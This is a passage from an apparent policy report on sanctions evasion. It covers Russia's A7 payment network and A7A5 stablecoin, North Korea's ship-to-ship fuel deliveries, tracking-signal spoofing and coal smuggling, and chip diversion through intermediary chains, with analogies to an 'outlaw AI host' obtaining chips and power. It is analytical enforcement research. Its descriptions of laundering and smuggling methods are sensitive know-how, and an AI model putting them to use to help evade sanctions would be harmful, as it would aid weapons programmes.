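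One major source of the cash is Sadovod, a huge wholesale market in southeast Moscow. Traders there bring brokers bags of rubles and instructions on whom to pay abroad. According to Ynet's *Israeli-born oligarch behind Russia's $14 billion sanctions-evading cash network* (2026), the brokers put the notes in numbered bags and send them to an A7 centre, where cashiers count the money and record the amounts. PSB deposits the cash in A7's accounts, and companies outside Russia arrange the payment, often through Kyrgyzstan or Hong Kong. The Chinese bank that receives the payment may not know the money came from Russia.

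The brokers had served market traders for years before A7 brought them into its network in late 2024. A7 handled about 126 billion rubles in cash in its first six weeks and 250 billion in June 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Кремлевская криптосеть подмяла под себя платежи в Китай продавцов с рынков Москвы* (2026). The June cash was worth about $3 billion, enough to cover about a third of Russia's imports from China in a typical month if all of it had paid for Chinese goods.

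Sadovod's traders sell clothing, jewellery and household appliances, so most of their payments are probably for ordinary goods. But A7's clients also include at least 25 Russian companies under US and EU sanctions, five of which make or supply combat drones, according to Meduza's *For Russia’s sanctions-busting A7 payment service, international transfers start with bags* (2026). Money.pl's *Kreml znalazł sposób. Tak Rosja wyprała miliardy dol* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that A7 moved about $7 billion through front companies and international banks, partly for purchases by the Russian military and intelligence services.

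The jacket sellers' payments therefore help hide the drone makers' payments. A bank that sees a Hong Kong company paying a Chinese factory can't tell whether a jacket seller or a drone maker is behind the payment, and blocking all such payments would mean giving up a lot of legitimate business. An outlaw AI host with little ordinary trade would find it much harder to hide its payments for chips.

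Cash hides where the rubles came from, but handling tons of it requires trucks, counting staff and detailed records. Outsiders know about the system because those records leaked. Cash also doesn't provide foreign currency, so the market traders still depend on exporters' earnings abroad.

### Garantex, Grinex and the ruble token

Russian importers, like Iranian ones, can also pay in dollar stablecoins such as USDT. For years Garantex was the main exchange for buying them with rubles, and it became known for its alleged role in ransomware payments and sanctions evasion, according to bne IntelliNews. Russian entrepreneur Sergey Mendeleev co-founded it in 2019.

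Authorities seized the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex in early 2025, and a new exchange called Grinex opened soon afterwards. Global Ledger, a blockchain-tracing firm, concluded that Grinex was a direct successor because Garantex's funds and customer balances moved there and the two websites looked alike. Garantex also seems to have partly survived. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025) describes Telegram services that still moved Garantex clients' money across borders.

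Grinex was also the main exchange for A7A5, a stablecoin worth one ruble that a Kyrgyz company, Old Vector, issues on A7's behalf. PSB holds the rubles that back it. Because Tether can freeze USDT, a business could keep its money in A7A5, which no outsider can freeze, and switch to USDT only when it needed to pay someone. This limits the risk of a freeze but doesn't remove it.

The United States sanctioned Grinex, A7 and Old Vector in August 2025. The operators of A7A5 then reportedly destroyed more than 80% of the tokens and reissued them through new wallets, so the new tokens had no direct link to sanctioned addresses. But Grinex's monthly USDT volume fell by about 60%, according to Global Ledger's *Sanctions Cut Grinex Volumes by ~60%, but the Platform Continues Operating*. In October 2025 the EU banned all transactions in A7A5, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets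 to circumvent sanctions against Russia*.

Grinex stopped operating on 16 April 2026, after reporting that thieves had taken roughly $13 million to $15 million of its customers' assets. New sanctions followed within a week, but use of A7A5 had already collapsed on the day of the shutdown, according to *One wallet now holds 94.5% of A7A5's supply* (Curtis, 2026). Earlier sanctions had probably helped make the token dependent on Grinex, since other exchanges had good reason to avoid it, so a fairly small theft was enough to stop most of its use.

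### What the token actually paid for

In August 2026, PSB's chairman put the token's total turnover at nearly $140 billion. FinCEN counted at least $179.1 billion from February 2025 to June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026). That averages $10.5 billion a month, equal to two thirds of Russia's monthly goods imports.

Such totals count every transfer. If one wallet sends $1 million in tokens to another and gets them back, the total rises by $2 million even though nobody has bought anything. Curtis, who works for the tracing firm Crystal Intelligence, removed these round trips to find the "net flow". In the three months after Grinex closed, A7A5 wallets received $3.58 billion, but only $0.67 billion (19%) changed anyone's balance. If the same share had applied all along, FinCEN's $179 billion would fall to about $34 billion,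 or $2 billion a month.

| Measure of A7A5 use | Monthly amount | Compared with Russia's goods imports (about $16bn a month) |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers, February 2025–June 2026 average | $10.5bn | 66% |
| Net flow, March 2026 (peak) | $2.37bn | 15% |
| Net flow, June 2026 | $68m | 0.4% |
| Transfers that look like real users', August 2026 | About $6m | 0.04% |

Even net flow overstates payments for imports, because some of it is A7's operators moving tokens between their own wallets and some is people changing rubles into dollars. The last row comes from *What the A7A5 stablecoin did after Grinex collapsed* by Smart, Curtis and Gorbach (2026), who found no evidence that the token was used to pay for oil, drone parts or other sanctioned goods.

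They also found that its users were mostly active during Moscow's waking hours, and saw no sign of East Asian users. But *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports that PSB's chairman claims 90% of the flow goes to Asia. The timing doesn't settle whether he is right, because an agent in Moscow who changed A7A5 into USDT to pay a Chinese factory would also be active during Moscow hours.

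A7's figures for its whole business deserve similar caution. In September 2025 Shor claimed that the company had handled over 7 trillion rubles, about $86 billion, in less than a year. Lawfare calculated that this would be about 11.8% of Russia's foreign trade. Estimates in Meduza put A7's share of Russian cross-border transfers at 15% to 19%, and the higher figure is the company's own. But Rowley reports that most of A7's payments start as cash, and the leaked records show only $14 billion of cash over nine months. Either those records are missing a lot of cash, or Shor's total includes some money more than once.

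### The channel in late 2026

Paying for ordinary goods seems to have become easier by mid-2026. In July, some Russian banks were charging small firms as little as 0.2% for transfers to China, according to NIA Federatsiya's *Расчеты малого и среднего бизнеса России с Китаем дешевеют* (2026). That is below the rate A7 advertised in September 2025, although the cheapest bank's fee is weak evidence of what buyers of sanctioned goods pay. In September 2026, Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja przerzuciła handel do Azji. Chiny zastąpiły UE, a płatności omijają banki* (2026) reported that between 50% and 80% of Russia's cross-border payments were going through alternative channels.

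The crypto part of the system has narrowed sharply, but it may recover. About $470 million of A7A5 still exists, nearly all of it in a few wallets, and Curtis thinks the operators are waiting for a chance to use it again. They lose little by waiting, because the token pays its holders 13% to 14% a year.

On 1 October 2026 the United States designated the payment network A7 a "significant transnational criminal organization". FinCEN also proposed a ban on certain transfers involving A7's sub-agents, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). A7 denies wrongdoing and says it has a modern compliance system. Two weeks after the designation, three of Russia's most senior officials joined its board, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Ministers Join Board of Key Trade Payments Firm A7* (2026), so the Russian government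 evidently means to keep it going.

An American ban applies directly only to American banks, and A7 says 78% of its transactions went through Chinese jurisdictions in 2025. The ban's effect will depend on whether Chinese banks fear losing their dollar accounts enough to refuse the sub-agents too. A7 can replace a shell company that a bank rejects, but each replacement needs a bank account and a believable line of business. If Chinese banks rejected these companies faster than A7 could set up new ones, payments would slow for the market traders as well as the drone makers.

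## How North Korea obtains fuel at sea and from Russia

North Korea produces almost no oil. Most households burn coal, while the army, the munitions factories and the elite's cars run on imported fuel. North Korea can pay for this fuel with stolen cryptocurrency and wages earned abroad, but the fuel still has to reach a North Korean port without another government stopping the ship.

### The cap

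In December 2017, UN Security Council Resolution 2397 limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum, such as diesel and petrol, to 500,000 barrels a year. A country that supplies any must report the amount to the Council's sanctions committee every 30 days and identify everyone involved in the sale, none of whom may have links to North Korea's weapons programmes. A separate cap allows up to 4 million barrels of crude oil a year, which suppliers must report every 90 days.

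The BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* (2024) puts North Korea's oil consumption at nine million barrels a year. The two import caps together would cover only half of that, even if the country imported all the crude it was allowed and refined it at home.

The system depends on suppliers to report their own sales. Reported deliveries of refined products came to about 60% of the cap in 2024, according to the MSMT. In 2025 they came to 483,139 barrels, or 96.6% of the cap, according to the Miami Herald's *South Korean lawmaker says North Korea evaded U.N. sanctions* (2026). Both totals are under the cap, but Russia has reported nothing since early 2024, and the UN Panel of Experts had found that North Korea exceeded the cap every year from 2018.

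### A delivery at sea

Before 2024, North Korea got much of its undeclared fuel by ship-to-ship transfer. No oil company may lawfully sell it more than the cap allows, so it bought from middlemen, whom the BBC describes as criminal networks. The middlemen's tanker often waited for the handover in Sansha Bay on China's east coast, which The Conversation calls a common staging area for North Korea's shadow fleet.

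Crews hide these voyages by switching off the ship's tracking signal or broadcasting a false position. Some also remove the flag and paint over the name, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*. The tanker meets a second ship at sea and pumps the fuel across, and the second ship unloads it in North Korea. The first tanker never has to enter a North Korean port, where a satellite might photograph it. The New Konk, a tanker that has been renamed many times, delivered oil this way in 2023. North Korea has also converted ordinary cargo ships to carry fuel, so investigators who look only for tankers will miss some deliveries.

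Baek's *43 G77 Member Countries Including the US Call for Suspension* reports that in 2020 a group of 43 countries, including the United States, counted 56 illegal deliveries totalling more than 1.6 million barrels, over three times the annual cap. But these transfers are risky, expensive and slow, according to Go Myong-hyun of South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy. The buyer needs two ships and has to pay middlemen to break the law.

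Foreign navies add slightly to the risk. In 2026 a New Zealand frigate covered about 180,000 square nautical miles of the Yellow Sea and East China Sea, monitored seven suspicious vessels and broadcast 60 radio warnings. Its task was to report ships, not to stop them. The insurer Steamship Mutual explained in 2018 that Resolution 2397 allows states to seize a ship in their own waters if it supplies fuel illegally. South Korea had seized two suspected suppliers by then, but ships that stay on the high seas are less likely to be seized.

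### Russia opens a port

On 7 March 2024 a North Korean tanker loaded oil at Vostochny, a port in Russia's Far East. *Blood and Oil*, by Byrne, Byrne and colleagues, uncovered the new trade using dozens of satellite images. According to Euromaidan Press' *FT* (2024), a summary of the *Financial Times* report on the images, at least five North Korean tankers collected oil there that month, in the first documented direct sea deliveries from Russia since the cap.

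A US official said Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels in March, a third of the annual cap, and that North Korea's imports for the year had exceeded the cap by the start of May (Daily Sabah's *US accuses Russia of shipping oil to N Korea above authorized levels*). Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN Panel's mandate three weeks after the first loading. Ashley Hess, who worked on the Panel until it closed, told the BBC that the Panel's experts had been tracking some of the ships and companies involved.

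Direct delivery eliminates the middlemen and the second ship. Go thinks the fuel is probably also better quality, and that North Korea may be getting it in exchange for munitions instead of money.

By early November 2024 the Open Source Centre, a British research group, had documented 43 voyages to Vostochny by more than a dozen North Korean tankers. The tankers all arrived with their tracking signals off. The UN had individually sanctioned the ships that made more than half of these voyages. Russia was therefore required to impound those ships when they entered its waters, but it filled them with oil.

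### How full were the tankers?

The Open Source Centre's figure of more than a million barrels is an estimate, because nobody outside the trade measured the oil. It multiplied the number of voyages by the capacity of each ship and by the share of that capacity it thought was filled. It put that share at 90%, judging from how low the tankers sat in the water as they arrived and left.

If the total was exactly one million barrels, the average tanker could hold about 25,800 barrels, since 43 voyages × 25,800 barrels × 90% full is roughly one million. The table keeps the number of voyages and the capacity fixed and varies only how full the tankers were.

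| Assumed fill | Oil delivered in 43 voyages | Share of the annual cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.11m barrels | 222% |
| 90% | 1.00m barrels | 200% |
| 75% | 0.83m barrels | 167% |
| 50% | 0.56m barrels | 111% |
| 45% | 0.50m barrels | 100% |

These voyages alone would have exceeded the cap unless the tankers were less than 45% full. That is unlikely, because some of the images show ships so low in the water that the researchers thought any more oil would sink them. Shadow fleet crews sometimes change how low a ship sits to make it look loaded or empty, but North Korea has little reason to make its illegal imports look bigger than they are.

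Missed voyages are a larger source of error. Cloud covered the port for all of August, and the researchers could not document any trips that month. At the rate of the other months, about six trips would have carried some 140,000 barrels. That is more than the estimate would gain if every tanker had been full. The researchers therefore treat a million barrels as a minimum.

### From 2024 to 2026

UNITED24 Media's *North Korea Receives 1.5 Million Barrels of Russian Oil* puts the total for 2024 at more than 1.5 million barrels. The figure is third-hand, since the outlet took it from The Moscow Times, which cited Russian state media, but it is plausible. A million barrels in about seven months of visible deliveries is roughly 140,000 a month, or 1.4 million over ten months.

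South Korea's spy agency thinks the trade was much larger in 2025. It estimates that North Korea imported more than 3.5 million barrels from China and Russia together, over seven times the cap. Suppliers reported less than half a million of those barrels. The agency considers China the main supply route, according to The Korea Times, but it is unclear how the unreported barrels divide between the two countries. If Russia kept up its 2024 pace, it would have delivered about 1.7 million barrels. At least another 1.3 million undeclared barrels would then have come from China, or from Russian deliveries not detected by the satellite method.

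The estimate is harder to check than the Open Source Centre's because an opposition lawmaker made it public without the ship counts behind it. The lawmaker also used it to criticise the South Korean government for imposing no new sanctions. But the estimate would have to be seven times too high for North Korea to have stayed within the cap.

Russia itself ran short of fuel in 2026 after Ukrainian drones damaged its refineries, and Moscow banned exports of diesel and petrol. In July and August Russia imported more than 176,000 tons of petroleum products from South Korean ports, a Ukrainian official said in MarineLink's *Russia Imports Petroleum Products From South Korea to Ease Fuel Crises* (2026). That is very roughly 1.4 million barrels, about as much as Russia seems to have sent to North Korea in all of 2024.

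The shortage gives Russia a reason to cut its deliveries, but Russia could probably sustain them. It pumps 1.5 million barrels of crude in about four hours, so North Korea's share is tiny compared with what Russian refineries process, even in a bad year.

### Coal going the other way

Ships also carry coal out of North Korea, although the UN has banned all North Korean coal exports since 2017. South Korea's spy agency estimates these exports at 1.5 million tons for 2025. At an assumed $80 a ton, that coal would be worth $120 million, about a tenth of the value of the cryptocurrency North Korea stole in 2024. The true volume may be much higher.

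In June 2026 the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights published its findings on the trade, based partly on 22 interviews with former prisoners, officials and others who had left the country. It found that companies tied to the defence ministry run almost all of the trade and that the income goes to the military and security agencies, AsiaOne reported. The miners include political prisoners, unpaid soldiers and descendants of South Korean prisoners of war who never got home after 1953.

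Sellers increasingly pass the coal off as Russian, and some ships fake voyages that would support that claim. In March 2026 the cargo ship Peaceful 8 broadcast a track towards the Russian Far East. Satellite images showed open sea at those positions and the ship loading coal at Wonsan, in North Korea. The Open Source Centre presented this case to the Security Council on 30 April, along with those of four other ships that had loaded coal or other banned cargo since November 2025 (United Nations' *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026)). One of the four, the Russian-flagged Orion, had broadcast its position from the port where it was loading.

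Similar traffic continued in the autumn. *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme* (Sokolin, 2026) found that at least 13 North Korean ships had broadcast positions near a coal terminal in the Russian Far East over about a month. The traffic was probably meant to disguise exports of coal or something else.

Some governments do seize ships. South Korea brought the Prada, also called the Sophia, into the port of Pyeongtaek in March 2026 and later confirmed that it had broken the sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea seizes cargo vessel suspected of violating UN sanctions* (2026). Satellite images had shown the ship loading coal at Nampo in September and December 2024, so the seizure came more than a year after its last known loading.

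Cambodia has seized three ships carrying North Korean cargo, according to a US government memorandum described in The Korea Herald's *Cambodia seized 3 vessels carrying N. Korean cargo* (2026). The memorandum gives no names, dates or type of cargo, so the ships may not have been carrying coal. Washington was explaining why it had exempted Cambodia from limits on American aid, so it had a reason to present Cambodia as a useful partner. It credited the seizures to its own security assistance. If its account is right, aid can persuade a government with little stake in the Korean dispute to enforce the sanctions.

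### Why the cap failed

The cap on North Korea's fuel imports failed because Russia, which controlled the port supplying the fuel, had stopped enforcing it. The shipments were easy to detect. Fuel should be one of the easier goods to ration because it is bulky and needs tankers and terminals, which commercial satellites can photograph. Within weeks of the first delivery, outsiders had identified the port, many of the ships and a rough monthly volume.

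The cap had never worked well. The South China Morning Post reported that Russia and China, North Korea's main suppliers, stopped the sanctions committee in 2018 and 2019 from declaring that the country had exceeded it. But as long as Russia kept its own ports closed to North Korean tankers, the cap at least made fuel more expensive and deliveries less certain. Once Russia opened Vostochny, North Korea avoided most of that expense and uncertainty. A tanker can sail from there to North Korea's east coast without entering any third country's waters, so a country willing to enforce the sanctions, such as South Korea, has no lawful place to seize it.

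The committee has been no more effective against the coal ships. The United States nominated seven of them for UN sanctions in December 2025. On 29 May 2026, ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service were still asking for a decision, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026). One of the seven was the Prada, which South Korea had been holding since March. Russia had called for easing the sanctions on North Korea, according to Financial News' *Russia Urges Easing of UN Sanctions on North Korea* (2026).

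An outlaw AI host with a similar protector next door could probably import fuel too, but this much would not power a large data centre. A million barrels of diesel, burned in generators at 40% efficiency, would supply about 77 megawatts for a year, and the largest AI data centres need around a gigawatt. Even the 3.5 million barrels that North Korea may have imported in 2025 would supply only about 270 megawatts. The host could use imported diesel for backup generators, but it would need power stations that run on another energy source for the rest of its electricity.

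## How components and machine tools reach Russia and Iran

Microchips are harder to track than fuel, because a box of them can go by ordinary air freight, while fuel travels in tankers that satellites can photograph. Russia needs foreign chips for its drones and missiles, and many of the chips carry the brands of companies in countries that forbid their sale to Russia. Russia also needs machine tools to shape metal parts, and it has had less trouble getting these than chips, even though they are much bigger.

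### The Common High Priority list

The coalition's Common High Priority (CHP) list covers the goods most critical to Russian weapons. Its 50 customs codes fall into six tiers, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* by Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) of KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics.

| Tier | Goods | Why they are on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Guided weapons need them, Russia doesn't make them, and few companies do |
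| 2 | Wireless and satellite-navigation electronics, passive components | Russia may make some, but prefers to buy from the countries behind the controls |
| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | Russian weapons contain them, but more countries sell them |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components | Russian weapons contain them |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Factories need it to produce circuit boards |
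| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Factories need them for precise metal parts |

Customs codes classify products by type, so the code for processors and controllers covers a chip for a washing machine as well as one for a missile. Exporters and banks can use the list to decide which sales to look at closely, but they still have to work out which buyers are lying.

### From the chipmaker to the weapons factory

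Chipmakers sell many of their products through approved wholesalers, called authorised distributors. In a typical diversion, a distributor sells chips to a reseller, which sells them to a trading company in Hong Kong or Türkiye. The trading company ships them to a Russian importer, which supplies the factory. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, describes "a chain of three or four intermediaries", according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone downed* (2026).

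Each company in this chain knows its own customer and often little more, so the companies with the most to lose from breaking American law tend to know the least about where a chip ends up. The chipmaker knows the distributor, and may know whom the distributor sold to. The distributor knows the reseller and what the reseller says about the final use. The trading company knows that its customer is Russian, but perhaps only the importer knows which factory wants the chips. Even the importer may deal with a subcontractor that has no obvious link to weapons. Business Standard's *US-made electronics found in Russian missiles* (2026) reported that Ukrainian intelligence connects 70 companies and 84 individuals with the production of a single type of Russian missile.

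The most detailed account of how chipmakers' checks fail is *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It examines the American chipmakers AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. All four screened customers against lists of banned companies, but those lists don't include newly opened trading companies.

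End-use declarations do little if nobody checks them. Customers on Texas Instruments' website only had to tick a box to confirm that they were not military users. When US officials asked about an online buyer who seemed to be supplying Russia, the company could provide only these confirmations.

None of the four companies audited all its distributors' export controls every year. In July 2023 an informant sent Texas Instruments the names of chips on their way to Russia, with photographs of the boxes. The chips had gone to a customer of the company's largest distributor. Texas Instruments and the distributor stopped selling to that customer, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor to check for similar customers.

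The companies were also slow to help trace chips after Ukraine recovered them. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), the British group that inspects captured weapons, had sent Analog Devices 20 requests by March 2024 and received no answers. Texas Instruments received more than 100 requests from August 2022 onwards and had sent CAR no findings by July 2024. AMD usually replied within three to four months with useful details, including the distributor's name. Intel took up to 14 months, and in one case only referred CAR to its public list of distributors.

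The chipmakers argued, plausibly, that their direct customers were not the main source of diversion, but they could have found out more about their indirect customers. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department gave them customs data to compare with their sales records, and all four found risky buyers. AMD then used commercial screening software and found another 11. Similar data had been available since at least June 2023, when KSE Institute published a report on the trade. Several banks contacted the institute about its data, but no chipmaker did.

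Some of the staff report's harsh criticisms are now out of date. Analog Devices had already stopped selling to brokers and blocked $66 million of suspicious sales in its 2023 financial year. Texas Instruments began working on CAR's requests after a Senate hearing in February 2024. But a buyer whom one distributor turns away can try another, so blocking $66 million of sales may have reduced Russia's supply of chips by less than that.

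### China and Hong Kong

Before the 2022 invasion, China supplied about 25–30% of Russia's CHP imports by value. It now supplies 75–85%, and direct exports from the countries that imposed the controls have almost disappeared. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, so Risinger and Hilgenstock added up what its trading partners report selling to it. They estimate these reports cover 97–98% of the trade, although figures for the United Arab Emirates are missing and those for Hong Kong are incomplete.

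For some products, Chinese manufacturers probably replaced European ones. In 2021, for example, Russia bought static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, about equally from China and from the countries that imposed the controls. By 2025, China supplied 95% of them.

Integrated circuits followed a different route. Hong Kong replaced the lost suppliers in two important product codes, one for processors and controllers and one for various other chips. Hong Kong makes few chips, so its traders were probably reselling foreign ones. Risinger and Hilgenstock think most of these chips may still come from the countries that imposed the controls.

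Russia also buys ready-made electronics. Until 2024, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments were the leading brands among components arriving from China, according to The Insider's analysis of Russian customs records. The largest supplier is now Nekom, a Hong Kong company that specialises in custom circuit boards. Declared electronics imports from China fell from $1.6 billion to $260 million in 2024, but the analysis counted only shipments worth more than $20,000. The average shipment of CHP goods in 2023 was worth about $11,000, based on figures in the Senate report, so the analysis probably missed many chip orders. Buyers splitting their orders could also explain some of the apparent fall.

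Ready-made boards are a problem for chipmakers because the buyer of the chips is a real electronics manufacturer in China. A Chinese manufacturer builds the flight computers for Russia's newest attack drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, specifically for Alabuga, the Russian site that assembles the drones. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that these computers contain Western chips. A chipmaker that checked this manufacturer would find a working factory that needs chips, and might not learn who buys the finished computers.

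### How much went through Russia's neighbours

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross between the four countries with few checks. Economists seem to disagree about how important this route became. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, found a sharp rise in European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence of large-scale diversion through the customs union.

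| | Chupilkin and colleagues | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
|---|---|---|
| Latest data | December 2022 | 2025 |
| Goods | 2,182 customs codes, some only partly under sanctions | The 50 CHP codes |
| Exporters | Mainly the EU and Britain | The EU and 11 other governments with export controls |
| Main test | Did sanctioned goods grow faster than other goods? | Did large exports once bound for Russia go to its neighbours instead? |
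| Result | Yes, by an extra 30% | Little evidence, with exceptions |

The two findings are mostly compatible, because a trade can grow quickly and still be small. Exports of sanctioned goods from the EU, Britain and the United States to the three countries rose by $4.3 billion between March and December 2022. That was less than 10% of the fall in these exporters' direct sales of such goods to Russia.

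The broader list also includes many goods that have little to do with weapons. For cars with certain petrol engines, the rise in exports to the three countries equalled more than 60% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. The figure was about 55% for porcelain tableware and over half for more than 230 product codes. A study of all sanctioned goods could therefore find heavy trade along a route that Russia's arms manufacturers used fairly little.

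The KSE figures also contain exceptions. Exports of network equipment to the customs union rose, mainly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. Exports from the Netherlands, Russia's main supplier before the war, show no such rise. This makes it less likely that the same sellers rerouted their old orders.

According to the Senate report, the four chipmakers' exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, which seems to support the idea of large-scale diversion. But the increase started from a very low level, and the figure counts individual chips regardless of price. The chipmakers exported far more to China and Hong Kong, so diverting even a small share of those exports could supply more chips than all of Kazakhstan's imports.

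Ito's later data, which run to 2024, also suggest that alternative suppliers mattered more than re-exports. He estimates that the controls cut direct EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93%, but he found only weak signs of resale. When Kazakhstan's imports of a high-priority good from the EU were 1% higher, its exports of that good to Russia were 0.02% higher. The figure was 0.08% for Türkiye and 0.09% for India. He did not test Armenia or Kyrgyzstan.

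Traders did move goods through the customs union, starting within weeks of the first sanctions, but this replaced only a small part of Russia's lost supply of critical goods. These studies measure the trade in dollars, though, and even a few million dollars' worth of the right chips could be enough for a great many drones.

### New Western chips in Russian drones

On 12 August 2026 Ukraine shot down a Russian Geran-4 drone over the Kyiv region. Ukrainian military intelligence found nearly 100 foreign components in the wreckage, according to *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026). Of the 12 with readable dates, seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024.

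A microcontroller with the markings of STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, dated from early February 2026, and a diode attributed to the American company Vishay dated from mid-February. The newest parts were timing chips from March that appear to come from CTS, another American company. They went from their maker to Russia, into a drone and on to Ukraine in less than five and a half months. A North Korean missile that CAR examined in 2024 had reached its target up to ten months after its newest parts were made.

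If the markings are genuine, the dates show that Russia isn't relying on a stockpile from before the war. Counterfeiters sometimes print newer dates on old chips, so confirmation from the makers would make the case much stronger. STMicroelectronics and Vishay said they no longer supply Russia but did not explain these parts, and CTS did not reply.

Russia has replaced many Western parts in its older drones. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the Geran-2. But Shumlianskyi reported that American companies made 76 of 98 foreign parts in a downed Geran-4 and 81 of 115 in a Geran-5 from September. One possible reason is that engineers designed the newer drones around American chips for performance and will replace them later. These counts weight a simple diode and a processor equally, so they don't show how hard the American parts would be to replace. The American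 share was over three quarters in the Geran-4's onboard computer alone, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026).

Some components are ordinary consumer goods. Ukraine recovered eight prepaid Lithuanian SIM cards, bought and activated in 2024, from drones that Russia launched in 2025. A drone can use a SIM card to send its location and video over a mobile network, and a foreign card makes these transmissions look like normal phone traffic.

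### Machine tools

Russia's imports have risen since the controls began in only one of the six CHP tiers, machine tools and their parts, even though machine tools should be easier to control than chips. A computer-controlled lathe is heavy and expensive, and the maker can give each one a serial number and often knows where it is installed.

Before the invasion, Russia bought most of these machines from the countries that now forbid the sale. It has since turned to China, where by 2025 it was paying about four times as much as other customers. Chinese companies can supply the machines because China makes machine tools and has not joined the controls. Russia has few other sellers, so it has to accept their prices.

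Russian factories evidently still want Japanese and South Korean machine tools, even though Chinese ones are freely available. According to The Insider, the leading brand of metalworking machine reaching Russia through China in 2024 was Tsugami, which is Japanese. Its shipments had grown about 150-fold since 2021. Tsugami has a factory in China, so some of these machines may never have passed through Japanese customs. Tsugami and the South Korean brand Hyundai Wia together accounted for 21% of Russia's imports of Western-brand metalworking equipment.

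### Iran's buyers

CAR's Damien Spleeters told the Senate subcommittee that Iran gets chips from the same world market in a similar way. In February 2023, after Iranian drones appeared in Ukraine, the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules on Iran to a category of low-grade goods made abroad with American technology.

Some buyers have help from inside a chipmaker. In December 2024 US prosecutors in Boston charged Mahdi Sadeghi, an employee of Analog Devices, and Mohammad Abedini, whose company in Tehran makes navigation units for Iranian military drones. The prosecutors alleged that Abedini set up a front company in Switzerland and that Sadeghi helped it get American electronics and technology. According to the charges, one of his company's units guided the drone that killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024.

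Auditing distributors would not have exposed such a scheme, because the front company dealt directly with the chipmaker. It can also be hard to bring a foreign buyer to trial. Italian police arrested Abedini in Milan at the request of the United States, but Italy released him less than a month later and he returned to Iran.

### Why cheap parts are hard to control

Russia imported $8.8 billion of CHP goods between January and October 2023, in more than 800,000 transactions. That is over 2,600 a day, far too many for investigators to examine one by one. They are also hidden among a much larger volume of lawful trade. China alone imported about $349 billion of semiconductors that year, roughly 40 times the value of Russia's CHP imports.

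Cheap chips are also interchangeable. Many have no serial number, so a distributor can't tell which customer resold a particular chip. A buyer can spread an order over several sellers or switch to a similar model. An AI accelerator is easier to track because it costs far more and comes from very few companies.

Governments therefore depend on companies to stop suspicious sales, and fines are one way to push them to do so. American fines over exports to Russia have been small. The Commerce Department has imposed six such fines on companies since January 2025, totalling $5.6 million, according to YAC News. Over the same period it fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for exports to China. The head of the department's export-control bureau told Congress that its penalties rose more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, but evidently little of that money came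 from Russian cases.

Higher fines would probably make chipmakers and distributors more careful. Banks face large penalties for missing suspicious payments, which may be why they contacted KSE Institute when chipmakers did not. But a chipmaker can't reasonably know every customer four sales away, and fining it for honest mistakes might mainly push it to drop small buyers. Fines are also useless against a Hong Kong company that has no American assets and can quickly shut down.

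The main American tool against such companies is the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a special licence. By August 2024 the Commerce Department had added more than 1,000 entities from over 35 countries because of Russia's war. Before it listed seven companies over AI chips on 25 November 2026, it had added no one for more than a year. Buyers can keep replacing listed companies with new ones, so the list loses much of its value if it isn't updated for a year.

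Enforcement also lacks staff and money. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 the subcommittee called the Commerce Department's efforts "inadequate" and said the department needed more funding. Ukraine's prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components and sent other governments 28 requests for legal assistance. Vlasiuk wants those governments to prosecute the intermediaries. Prosecution would be slower than blacklisting, but intermediaries would find it harder to escape by registering a new company.

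## How many AI chips reach sanctioned states

AI accelerators should be easier to keep away from sanctioned states than the cheap chips in a missile. Russia may still have obtained thousands of the roughly 20 million accelerators worldwide. The evidence comes mostly from trade records, which probably miss some shipments.

### Nvidia products in Russian customs data

On 5 December 2026 Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, published an investigation into Russia's imports of products from Nvidia, the American maker of the H100 and B300. Customs data showed that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since February 2022, according to a Latvian summary, nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026). EU or US sanctions already covered most of these goods when they were exported. The Russian companies bought the products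 from more than 300 other companies, in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and especially China, rather than directly from Nvidia.

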